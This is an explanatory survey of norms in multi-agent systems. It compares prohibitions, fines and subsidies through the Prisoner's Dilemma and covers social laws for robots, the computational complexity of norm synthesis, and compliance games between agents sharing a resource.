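# Norms and stable outcomes in multi-agent systems: prohibitions, sanctions and payments compared

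## Norms, games and two kinds of stability

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents (programs, robots or people) that act in a shared environment, each pursuing its own goals. Examples include trading programs on one exchange and delivery robots from different companies in one building. The agents usually work for different owners, so their goals may conflict, and agents that each choose sensibly for themselves can produce a result they all dislike. The system's designer can respond by forbidding certain actions, or by allowing every action and using a tax or subsidy to change what the agents gain from it.

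A norm is a rule that forbids some actions, and it may depend on the state of the system or on its history. For example, "No robot may enter a corridor while another robot is in it" depends on the state. The norms in force make up the normative system. How agents act under a norm depends on how the designer enforces it and on what an agent stands to gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, gives a way to work this out.

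### One dilemma and three repairs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In this game, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, two programs sharing a network link could cooperate by sending data at a moderate rate or defect by flooding the link. Each cell below lists the first agent's payoff first.

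| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy profile is one strategy for each agent, which together determine the outcome. For example, "the first cooperates, the second defects" is a strategy profile that yields payoffs of 0 and 5. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Nor are the two profiles in which only one agent defects, because the cooperating agent can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, yet both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

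The most direct repair is a norm against defecting, enforced by regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible. For example, the operator of the link could cap the sending rate in hardware. Each agent then has one action left, so the only remaining profile is mutual cooperation, which is a Nash equilibrium because no agent has another action to deviate to. In a model where the system moves from state to state, regimentation can take a slightly different form. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, describe regimenting norms that make a forbidden move lead back to the state it started from, so an agent can still attempt the action but it has no effect.

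Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, is not always available. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, gives the example of a library, which cannot make it impossible for readers to keep books too long but can penalise them for it. A sanction of this kind leaves the forbidden action possible but, if it is large enough, makes it irrational. Sanctions are sometimes preferable even where regimentation would also work, because a designer cannot foresee every circumstance, and an agent that is able to break a rule can still do so in an emergency that the rule's author did not anticipate.

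Suppose the designer charges a fine *f* for each defection. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting now brings 5 − *f* and cooperating brings 3, so cooperating is better if *f* exceeds 2. Against a partner who defects, defecting brings 1 − *f* and cooperating brings 0, so cooperating is better if *f* exceeds 1. A fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the partner does. With a fine of 1.5, an agent does best to defect on a cooperator (3.5 against 3) and to cooperate with a defector (0 against −0.5), so mutual defection is no longer stable and the stable profiles are the two in which one agent exploits the other.

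A subsidy *s* for cooperating leads to the same threshold. Against a cooperator the agent compares 3 + *s* with 5, and against a defector it compares *s* with 1, so any subsidy above 2 makes cooperation dominant. An agent looks only at the gap between its two actions, and taking an amount from one side does the same to the gap as adding it to the other. With a fine or a subsidy of 3, the payoffs become:

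| Strategy profile | Original game | Fine of 3 for defecting | Subsidy of 3 for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 3, 5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 5, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 1, 1 |

Both agents cooperate in equilibrium under either the fine or the subsidy. The threat of the fine is enough to prevent defection, so the designer never collects it. Under the subsidy, the designer pays out 6 every time the agents play.

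The threat does have to be believable, and somebody has to carry it out when an agent defects after all. Grossi and colleagues treat the enforcer as one more agent, with payoffs of its own, who chooses between punishing and rewarding and may well neglect the job. A norm for the enforcer then becomes necessary, and that norm needs enforcing too. The regress ends only at a level where the designer can regiment the norm or make the penalty automatic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the fine is automatic by assumption. (Formal models of sanctions, in which the penalty is part of the game, belong to a later case.)

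### Deviating in groups

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating alone. Agents that can sign binding agreements may also deviate together, so the relevant stability concept for them is the core, the set of strategy profiles from which no group can jointly deviate and be sure of making every member strictly better off, whatever the other agents do. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, adopt this cautious definition because a group's success can depend on how outsiders respond.

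In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, lies outside the core. The two agents can switch to cooperation together, which raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3, and there are no outsiders to respond.

Mutual cooperation, by contrast, is in the core. The two agents cannot both do better, since no cell of the table gives each of them more than 3. An agent acting alone could get 5 by defecting, but it can guarantee itself only 1, because its partner may also defect. That is less than the 3 it already has, so this deviation does not rule out mutual cooperation. The profiles in which only one agent defects are not in the core, because the cooperating agent gets 0 and can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only outcome in the core, so the core and the set of Nash equilibria have no member in common.

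This result depends on assumptions that Nash equilibrium does not make. Nash equilibrium assumes that the partner's action stays fixed, in which case a lone defector would get 5. The core assumes instead that agents can hold each other to an agreement and can react when one of them breaks it. Gutierrez and colleagues state that they take the means of making binding agreements as given and do not model it. They also concede that the worst case may include replies that no sensible outsider would choose, and they study a variant that counts only credible ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the reply that deters defection is plausible, since defecting is the partner's best answer to a defector. Still, mutual cooperation is stable here only for agents that have some way to bind themselves. Without one, the predicted outcome is again mutual defection.

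A strong Nash equilibrium meets a stricter condition: no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay fixed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because both agents gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation, and in every other profile a single agent gains by switching to defection.

### Games without a last round

Robots and network programs interact repeatedly. The usual model for them is the concurrent game, which is played on a graph of states. In each round all agents choose actions at once, and the rounds continue for ever. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma needs five states, one for the start and one for each of the four pairs of choices, so that the current state records what the agents did last. A run is the endless sequence of states that results from play. A strategy is a plan that picks an action for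 every possible history, for example "cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect for ever".

Researchers specify what a run should look like with temporal logic formulas. These are built from ordinary statements and a few operators, chiefly **G** for "always", **F** for "eventually", **X** for "in the next state" and **U** for "until". For example, **G** ¬*crash* means that the system never crashes, and **GF** *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often. A designer's objective and an agent's goal can both be written as formulas of this kind. An agent with goal preferences cares only whether its formula is true.

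*Cooperative Concurrent Games* contains a small example of such preferences. One agent controls whether *p* is true in each round, another controls *q*, and both have the goal **G**(*p* ∧ *q*). If both keep their variables false forever, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can reach the goal alone. The profile is not in the core, because together they can guarantee the goal. So a bad equilibrium does not require a conflict of interest.

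Other agents care about amounts, and the standard measure for them is the mean payoff, an agent's long-run average reward per round. *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-agent example with a middle state, a left state that rewards the first agent and a right state that rewards the second. The agents leave the middle only if they choose the same direction. If the first always chooses left and the second always chooses right, they stay in the middle and earn 0 for ever, which is a Nash equilibrium. Taking turns would earn each of them a reward every fourth round, an average of ¼, so the deadlock is outside the core. Taking turns requires memory, because the middle state looks the same whichever side they visited last.

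### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, which makes prediction easy. Concurrent games often have many, so a designer can check whether the objective holds in at least one of them (the existential question, E-Nash) or in all of them (the universal question, A-Nash). *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) studies a principal who wants assurance about what other agents will do, and explains that only a "yes" to the universal question applies to every equilibrium the agents may reach.

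In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, E-Nash and A-Nash can have different answers. Suppose the objective is that both agents cooperate infinitely often, and each agent cares about its mean payoff. If both follow "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever", they average 3. An agent that deviates by defecting gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, so its long-run average is at most 1 and it gains nothing by defecting. This is a Nash equilibrium that meets the objective, so the answer to E-Nash is yes. Defecting in every round regardless of history is also an equilibrium, with an average of 1 each, because neither agent gains by cooperating alone. This equilibrium does not meet the objective, so the answer to A-Nash is no.

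Whether E-Nash or A-Nash matters depends on how much influence the designer has after setting the rules. E-Nash may be enough for a designer who can recommend a strategy profile and expects the agents to start there, but a designer who has no further influence after publishing the rules needs A-Nash. In this example, regimentation satisfies both, since agents that cannot defect cooperate in every round. Fines and subsidies need a new calculation in infinite games, where threats about later rounds can sustain equilibria that the one-shot calculation rules out.

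If a game has no Nash equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is trivially yes, because there is no equilibrium that fails the objective. A careful designer therefore also checks that an equilibrium exists. The same two questions apply to the core, and the same problem arises when the core is empty. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* proves that the core is never empty when agents have goal preferences, but it can be empty when they have mean payoffs.

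### Norms as rules and norms as equilibria

So far a norm has been something that a designer adds to a game, helping to define it. Philosophers and social scientists often use the word differently, for a pattern of behaviour that is itself an equilibrium, and so one of the game's solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) traces this view to Thomas Schelling (1960), David Lewis (1969) and Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1977). Driving on the left is the standard example. Few drivers mind which side they use, but each keeps left because the others do, so the expectation is self-fulfilling and needs no legislator.

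The second sense doesn't fit the Prisoner's Dilemma well, because cooperation is not an equilibrium there. According to the encyclopedia, Cristina Bicchieri's answer is that a social norm changes the game people are playing. Someone who expects others to cooperate, and believes they expect the same in return, comes to prefer cooperating. The dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. For the designer, such a norm makes the answer to E-Nash "yes" but leaves the answer to A-Nash "no", which is less than a fine above 2 achieves in a single round.

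Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, argue that neither sense is enough alone, and propose that institutions are rules in equilibrium. They use the American speed limit to show why rules alone are not enough. Where the sign shows 65 miles per hour, many drivers go between 65 and 75, the police let small excesses pass, and drivers have reason to stay below roughly 75. The effective rule is the one in equilibrium. They use mutual defection to show why equilibria alone are not enough. It is stable, but nobody would call it an institution, since each agent would defect whatever the other did and there is nothing to coordinate.

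In the nine cases, "norm" mostly has the first sense, a rule that someone designs or computes and then imposes. The second sense still matters, as the speed limit shows, because when agents can still break a rule, whether they obey it again depends on the equilibria.

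## Traffic laws for robots: rules designed in advance and assumed to be obeyed

In the early 1990s the Gofer project at Stanford planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, with different members of the department programming different robots. Nobody could write a single program for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would have spent most of their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed an approach between central control and constant negotiation. The designer fixes some rules in advance, and every programmer follows them and can count on everyone else's robots to do the same. The simplest example is keeping to the right of a corridor, which prevents head-on collisions without a central controller or any messages. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a set of rules a social law, which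 is a normative system that the designer completes before the agents start to run.

### Three laws for a grid

Their worked example is an *n* × *n* grid, like the aisles of a warehouse, with *m* robots on it. In each time unit, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Robots receive new destinations at unpredictable times. The law has to prevent collisions while still letting each robot reach its destination.

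If the robots have no sensors, one solution is to keep them all moving around a single loop that passes through every cell. The loop runs up the rightmost column, left along the top row, then back and forth through the other columns down to the bottom row and back to the rightmost column. All robots advance one cell at a time in the same direction, so the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide. This rule fixes every move, which leaves the programmers nothing to decide. It can also make trips long, since a robot may need *n*² − 1 steps to reach its destination. On a 100 × 100 grid, it takes 9,999 steps to reach the cell directly behind it.

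Another law for robots without sensors leaves the route open but fixes how long it takes. All robots circulate from a cell *x* near the bottom right corner to the top left corner *g*, then along the top row, down the right-hand column and back to *x*. Between *x* and *g*, a robot moves only left and up, in any order, and stays off the top row until it reaches *g*. Every such route has the same length, so robots that left *x* at different times are always at different distances from *g* and can't be in the same cell. A full circuit takes 4*n* − 4 steps, or 396 on the 100 × 100 grid. A robot with several destinations may need several circuits, because a single route often won't pass through all of them.

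The most elaborate law assumes that robots can sense the cells next to them and that the number of robots is small relative to the grid, roughly √*n*. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, with blocks of 2*m* × 2*m* cells between the streets. Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. A robot may turn only a small number of times, *k*, before it enters a block. Inside the block it waits for a set period and then crosses in a set number of steps, so the argument about distances to *g* applies again.

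Under this law a robot can reach a cell *t* steps away in *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) time units, where *o*(*n*) becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A journey of *n* steps therefore takes about 3*n* time units, a modest improvement on 4*n*. Nearly all of the extra time is the wait inside the block, which lasts 2*n* + *ckm* units (*c* is the time a first move from rest takes) and lets the other robots reach their own goals. The larger gains are that a robot can plan its own order of visits and can switch off while it waits, so a long journey uses hardly more energy than on an empty grid.

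If robots can restart easily, the designer can drop the wait, and a journey takes about *ct*. With *c* = 1.5, that is 50% longer than on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that good acceleration may be more useful to a team of robots than sophisticated communication.

### Useful laws, and why they are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. To study whether a computer could find one, they used a general model in which an agent has a set of states and a set of actions. A constraint is a pair (*a*, φ) that forbids action *a* in every state where the statement φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints with at most one for each action.

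The result of an action usually depends on what other agents do, which the social law restricts. The model therefore includes the law in a function *T*(*s*, *a*, *sl*), which gives the set of states that may follow when an agent takes action *a* in state *s* under the social law *sl*. Without traffic rules, turning left at a junction may end in a completed turn or a collision. With suitable rules, only the completed turn is possible. A stricter law can remove states from the set but never add any, and a forbidden action has no successor states.

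The designer then marks as focal the states that agents may have to travel between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to bring it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes the remaining actions more predictable but leaves fewer of them, so a law can fail by being too loose or too strict.

Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. The proof shows that a fast method for finding laws would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. In 3-SAT, one must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a set is true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations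 with "or".

For the clauses (*x* or *y* or not-*z*) and (not-*x* or *y* or *z*), the proof builds an agent with states 1, 2 and 3 and one action for each literal. The agent can move from state 1 to state 2 by any action in the first clause, but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. For example, *x* works only if the law forbids not-*x*. The actions in the second clause move the agent from state 2 to state 3 under the same condition, and a further action always leads back to state 1. The focal states are 1 and 3.

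A useful law must let the agent get past both clauses. The agent cannot use *x* at one step and not-*x* at the other, because *x* works only when the law forbids not-*x*. The actions it uses therefore correspond to consistent truth values that make every clause true. Here, a law that forbids not-*y* is enough, because *y* then works at both steps. This law corresponds to setting *y* to true. Conversely, any truth values that satisfy the clauses give a useful law.

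A designer has to find a law only once, before the system runs, so the result is less discouraging than it looks. Shoham and Tennenholtz also show that finding a law takes polynomial time if an agent's state splits into a few independent components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few rules affect each one.

### Choosing among useful laws

A system may have many useful laws, and some forbid far more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose two criteria for choosing. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Their example is a ring of stations around which vehicles move. "Always move clockwise" is useful, since every vehicle reaches every station and the gaps never change, but it is not minimal. The following law is:

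- A vehicle may not stay where it is if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A vehicle may move anticlockwise only if the two stations behind it are both free.

If one vehicle is directly behind another, the one in front may not stay or reverse. It must move forward, so the follower can safely take its place. If there is one empty station between them, the vehicle in front may stay but not reverse, so the two cannot meet in the gap. Moving clockwise is always legal, so vehicles can still reach every station. Any further freedom, such as letting a vehicle stay when another is right behind it, would require a new restriction on the follower.

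The second criterion, simplicity, concerns what an agent must be able to perceive to obey the law. A law groups an agent's states into classes and allows the same actions in every state of a class. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other's classes and splits none. On the ring, "always clockwise" has a single class and needs no sensors. The minimal law has three classes, and a vehicle has to see two stations back to know which class it is in. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a country road. The usual rule lets a driver overtake when nothing is coming. This works by day, but at night with poor headlamps a complete ban may be better.

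Designing a law is hard under either criterion. Even deciding whether a useful law would stay useful if a single prohibition were lifted is NP-hard. So is deciding whether a useful law exists that allows each agent the same actions in all its states. A fast algorithm exists for the special case in which each agent has a fixed plan to protect. It follows the plans step by step and forbids only actions that would disrupt the other agent's plan.

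### Objectives as formulas, and norms from data

A designer may want something other than usefulness. In 2007 Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge generalised the problem by letting the designer state the objective in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which adds claims about ability to the temporal operators. For example, ⟨⟨*G*⟩⟩**F** *p* means that the group *G* has a strategy that eventually makes *p* true, whatever the other agents do. Usefulness is then a set of such claims, one for each agent and each pair of focal states.

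A designer can then search for a law by choosing a set of moves to forbid, deleting them from the model, and running a model checker, a program that decides whether a formula is true in a model. Each check is fast, but with only 20 moves that might be forbidden, there are already more than a million sets to consider. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2007 findings that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete for arbitrary ATL objectives, and takes polynomial time if the objective is a plain propositional formula, without claims about time or ability.

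*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows the same logic inside the law itself. A rule could then let a robot enter a corridor only if the robot already there still has a way out. Norm synthesis, the automatic computation of a law that meets the objective, remains NP-complete. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that whenever a formula can distinguish two states, a reasonably short formula can too. This rules out the possibility that the shortest suitable condition is too long to write down in polynomial time. They expect synthesis to become far harder once conditions may refer to the past, as in norms with memory.

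All these methods start from a complete model of the system. In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to open systems because agents come and go, changing the set of possible states.

Norms can also be designed from recorded behaviour. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume a collection of traces, or finite records of what happened, each labelled by whether the outcome was acceptable. They look for a norm of the form "once *C* has happened, *P* is forbidden until *D*", such as a speed limit that applies from entering a school zone until leaving it. The norm must be violated in every trace with an unacceptable outcome and in none with an acceptable one.

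Such a norm doesn't always exist. If *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ is a good trace and *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ a bad one, no norm of this form separates them, because repeating a state creates no new pattern to prohibit. Deciding whether one exists is again NP-complete, by another reduction from 3-SAT, and the same holds for obligations and for finding the smallest adequate change to an existing norm. The traces record how agents behaved before the norm was in force, and agents may behave differently afterwards, so a norm that separates the old traces perfectly may fail to produce good new ones.

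### Laws that a cautious agent has no reason to break

The guarantees for designed laws hold only if all agents obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge this and ask how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Obedience is a choice that each agent makes in a game with the others. In their grid, for example, a robot that skips its compulsory wait under the law with streets and blocks arrives about 2*n* time units sooner, but the proof that no robots collide then no longer applies to any of them.

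Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, gave a first answer, for two agents who choose once. He assumes that each agent is a maximin agent, which judges a strategy by its worst possible payoff. This suits a firm that has contracted to deliver a certain number of tasks and cares about what it can promise. A law leaves each agent a set of allowed strategies, and it is useful if each agent has an allowed strategy that guarantees at least some threshold *t* when the other obeys. It is stable if it meets two further conditions, both on the assumption that the other agent obeys:

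- No forbidden strategy has a better worst case than the best allowed one.
- All of an agent's allowed strategies guarantee it the same payoff.

His main result is that a stable law can exist where no stable convention does, a convention being a law that leaves each agent exactly one strategy. In his example both agents can choose *A*, *B*, *C* or *D*, and any combination of *A* and *B* gives each of them 1. For the second agent, *C* does well against *B* and badly against *A*, and *D* the reverse. If a good result pays 2 and a bad one 0, the second agent faces these payoffs when it considers deviating:

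| Second agent's strategy | First plays *A* | First plays *B* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* or *B* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *C* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *D* | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A convention that tells both agents to play *A* is unstable, because the second agent could switch to *D* and get 2. The law "do not play *C* or *D*" is stable, because it leaves each agent free to play *A* or *B*, so a deviator doesn't know which of the two it will meet. The first agent is deterred too, since it can lose by playing *C* against *B* or *D* against *A*.

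This argument depends heavily on the agents being cautious, though. If the second agent cares about its average payoff and thinks the first will play *A* with probability 0.6, it expects 1.2 from *D* and will break the law. A game may also have no stable law. Tennenholtz gives an example in which each agent has two strategies, and one agent always gains by matching the other's choice while the other always gains by avoiding a match. This game has no stable law for any threshold. Deciding whether a game has a stable law is NP-complete.

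In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, no stable law can guarantee both agents more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. An agent can be sure of more than 1 only if its partner is forbidden to defect, so the law would have to forbid both from defecting. But an agent that defects while its partner obeys gets 5 instead of 3, so each has a reason to break the law. Something outside the law, such as a fine, therefore has to change the payoffs.

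### What agents keep if all of them obey

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to settings where actions have uncertain results and agents collect rewards instead of reaching goals. It introduces a measure called α-robustness. Suppose each agent plans as if it were alone, with the others doing nothing or following some other fixed default. Let *E*ᵢ be the reward agent *i* expects from its best plan on that assumption. The system is α-robust if every agent still collects at least α*E*ᵢ when all of them carry out such plans together. If α is 1, the agents lose no reward by ignoring each other when they plan.

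In a simple example, two robots start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Each earns 1 by reaching the other's starting corner, but both get 0 if they collide. Without a law, neither can guarantee itself more than 0. If a law allows only clockwise moves, they follow each other round without colliding and each earns 1.

To compute α, Fernandez and colleagues find every action that is optimal for each agent planning alone. For each agent in turn, an imaginary controller then chooses everyone's actions from these to make that agent's reward as low as possible. α is the lowest ratio of this reward to *E*ᵢ across all agents. On longer grids, robots that had to swap corners had a low α without a law, because many routes were equally short and some combinations of them led to collisions. A clockwise rule raised α to 1 as long as every move succeeded.

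Fernandez and colleagues compare laws by the product α*E*ᵢ, because a law with a high α may also have lowered *E*ᵢ. When fast moves sometimes went astray, combining the clockwise rule with a rule that robots always move slowly helped on short grids but not on long ones, where the lost time outweighed the added safety.

A high α also does not mean that agents will obey. Both α and *E*ᵢ describe agents that keep to the law, so neither measures what an agent would gain by breaking it, and Fernandez and colleagues leave incentives to future work. In the two-by-two grid, obedience happens to be a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that goes anticlockwise while the other obeys runs into it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, obedience is not an equilibrium. Under a law that permits only cooperation, with cooperation as the default, each agent expects 3 when it plans alone and gets 3 when both act, so α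 is 1, but an agent that breaks the law while its partner obeys gets 5.

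## Two agents sharing a resource: obeying the norm as a game

In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) treat obedience as a move in a game. Before the system starts, each agent decides once whether to comply with the whole norm or ignore it.

Their system is a graph of states connected by transitions. Each transition belongs to one agent, and agents move one at a time, unlike in a concurrent game. A norm is a set of forbidden transitions, and it must leave at least one allowed transition out of every state. When an agent complies, its forbidden transitions are removed from the graph.

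### One resource and a ladder of goals

In the running example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time, such as a single software licence. The system has two states, one for each holder. At each step, the holder either keeps the resource or passes it on, and the other agent has no move. Either agent may hold it at the start.

Each agent has a ranked list of goals, written in computation tree logic (CTL). CTL puts **A** ("on every path from here") or **E** ("on some path from here") in front of each temporal operator. Both agents want the resource as often and for as long as possible, so their lists have the same form. In the table, *p* means that the agent with those goals has the resource.

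| Level | Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | Nothing at all |
| 1 | **EF** *p* | The agent may get the resource at some point |
| 2 | **EG EF** *p* | On some path, getting it always remains possible |
| 3 | **EF EG** *p* | The agent may reach a point from which it could keep it for ever |
| 4 | **AG EF** *p* | Whatever happens, getting it always remains possible |
| 5 | **EF AG** *p* | The agent may reach a point from which it is sure to keep it for ever |
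| 6 | **AG AF** *p* | Whatever happens, it gets the resource again and again |
| 7 | **AG**(**AF** *p* ∧ **EG** *p*) | As level 6, and it could always keep the resource for ever |
| 8 | **AG** *p* | It always has the resource |

An agent's utility is the highest level that holds from both starting states. The levels are ranks, so 7 is better than 6 for the same agent, but adding or comparing different agents' levels is meaningless.

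Without a norm, both agents have utility 4. Agent 1 can always still get the resource if agent 2 passes it on, but agent 2 might also keep it forever, so level 6 fails. Level 5 fails because the goals cover every path in the graph, including those on which agent 1 itself gives the resource away.

Suppose a norm forbids agent 1 to keep the resource and leaves agent 2 free. Agent 2 is sure to get the resource again and again, and may keep it for as long as it likes, so it rises to level 7. Agent 1 stays at level 4, since it still depends on agent 2 to release the resource. Compared with having no norm, the benefit is 0 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. A norm that binds only agent 2 reverses these numbers. If the norm binds both, the resource changes hands at every step. Each agent gets it again and again but can never keep it, so both reach level 6, a benefit of 2 each.

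The figure of 3 depends on how the logic defines "always". The paper's formal definition includes the present state, so agent 2 fails level 7 whenever agent 1 holds the resource, which leaves agent 2 at level 6 with a benefit of 2. The published numbers are correct only if "always" means "from the next step on". The difference matters because an agent with a benefit of 2 would gain nothing by being the only one to disobey, and the dilemma below would not arise.

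### The compliance game

Take the norm that tells both agents to pass the resource on. If both comply, it has its full effect. If only agent 1 complies, the result is the same as under a norm that binds agent 1 alone, and if neither complies, nothing changes. The benefits therefore form a game, with agent 1's benefit first:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
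| Agent 1 disobeys | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

- **Both comply.** Either agent can move from 2 to 3 by disobeying alone, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.
- **Only agent 1 complies.** Agent 1 has 0 and would still have 0 if it disobeyed. Agent 2 has 3 and would drop to 2 by complying. Neither gains by a change, so this is an equilibrium.
- **Only agent 2 complies.** The same argument applies with the agents exchanged.
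- **Neither complies.** An agent that starts to comply alone still has 0, so this is an equilibrium too.

The game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that a lone complier loses nothing by complying, whereas a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses 1 by cooperating. This tie makes the two outcomes in which only one agent complies stable, but only weakly, since the complying agent would do equally well by disobeying. Disobeying is never worse for an agent and is better whenever the other complies, so a cautious designer should expect both to disobey.

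The agents also cannot make their obedience conditional on each other's, as the players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can. Retaliation would be difficult here anyway, because an agent that never gets the resource back never gets a move. (A penalty for hoarding could remove the temptation, but a designer can subtract a fine only from utilities that are amounts, and these are ranks.)

### Norms that pass the Nash test

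Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a Nash implementation if it forbids at least one transition and universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium of the compliance game. The resource example is small enough to test every norm. In each state the norm may forbid keeping the resource, forbid passing it on, or forbid nothing, so there are nine norms, including the empty one.

| What the norm requires | Utilities if all comply | Both gain? | Nash implementation? |
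|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 4 | No | Excluded |
| Agent 1 passes it on | 4, 7 | No | Yes |
| Agent 2 passes it on | 7, 4 | No | Yes |
| Both pass it on | 6, 6 | Yes | No |
| Agent 1 keeps it | 5, 0 | No | Yes |
| Agent 2 keeps it | 0, 5 | No | Yes |
| Agent 1 passes it on, agent 2 keeps it | 0, 8 | No | Yes |
| Agent 1 keeps it, agent 2 passes it on | 8, 0 | No | Yes |
| Both keep it | 0, 0 | No | Yes |

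The only norm that benefits both agents is also the only one that fails the test. Even the worst norm passes. If both agents must keep the resource, whoever starts without it never gets it, and since either agent may be the unlucky one, neither can count on even level 1. Yet an agent that disobeys alone stays at 0, because the other still never passes the resource on. (They would both gain by disobeying together.)

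Ågotnes and colleagues describe a Nash implementation as giving everybody a positive incentive to comply, but their definition requires only that nobody gains by disobeying. Most of the norms in the table meet it because at least one agent they bind does equally well either way. Only two, those that require a single agent to keep the resource, make every agent they bind strictly better off obeying. A designer therefore has to check separately that a Nash implementation brings some benefit.

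The table also shows how a norm can do harm. Deleting transitions can only remove paths, so a goal that needs some path to exist can become false, as level 1 does when both agents must keep the resource. A goal that holds because of what happens on every path, such as level 6, survives any norm that everybody obeys, so such a norm cannot harm an agent that has only goals of this kind.

### Why finding such a norm is hard

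A model checker can test one norm quickly by comparing each agent's utility when it alone disobeys with its utility when everybody complies. As with social laws, the difficulty is the number of candidate norms. Deciding whether a system has any Nash implementation is NP-complete, even with two agents.

The proof starts from satisfiability, which is 3-SAT without the restriction to clauses of three. Ågotnes and colleagues turn the formula into a system in which agent 1 moves to a state labelled with a value for one of the variables, the paths meet again, and agent 2 then makes the same kind of move. A norm can forbid some of these moves. Each agent has two goals above the trivial one:

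- At level 1, the norm leaves all of the agent's own moves open.
- At level 2, the norm leaves both agents the same single value for every variable, and these values make the formula true.

If the formula is "*x*", a norm that forbids both agents to choose "*x* is false" brings both to level 2. An agent that disobeys can again choose either value of *x*, so neither agent reaches level 2 and the one that disobeyed drops to level 1. Universal compliance is therefore an equilibrium, and each agent has a strict incentive to comply if the other does.

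No assignment makes the formula "*x* and not-*x*" true, so no norm can reach level 2. Any non-empty norm forbids at least one agent a move, and that agent gets 0 if it complies and 1 if it disobeys, so no Nash implementation exists. In general, the system has a Nash implementation exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether some norm benefits every agent is also NP-complete, even with a single agent.

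The test also assumes that the designer knows every agent's goals. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, drop this assumption. In their model, only the agent knows how much each prohibition costs it, and an agent that expects compensation has reason to exaggerate. They therefore choose the law by auction. Agents report their costs, the designer selects restrictions based on their value minus the payments, and the payment rule makes honest reporting each agent's best policy on average. Selecting the law remains computationally hard, so they use a standard integer-programming solver for that step.

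### When some agents disobey anyway

A norm can pass the Nash test and still fail in practice. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, point out that disobedience may be accidental, as when a message about the rules never arrives, or plainly irrational, as with a computer virus. Better incentives help with neither. Penalties have limits too, because on a large open network it may be hard to notice a violation and harder still to punish somebody in another country. So they ask how much disobedience a norm can absorb, whatever its cause. (The α-robustness of Fernandez and colleagues, by contrast, assumes full obedience.)

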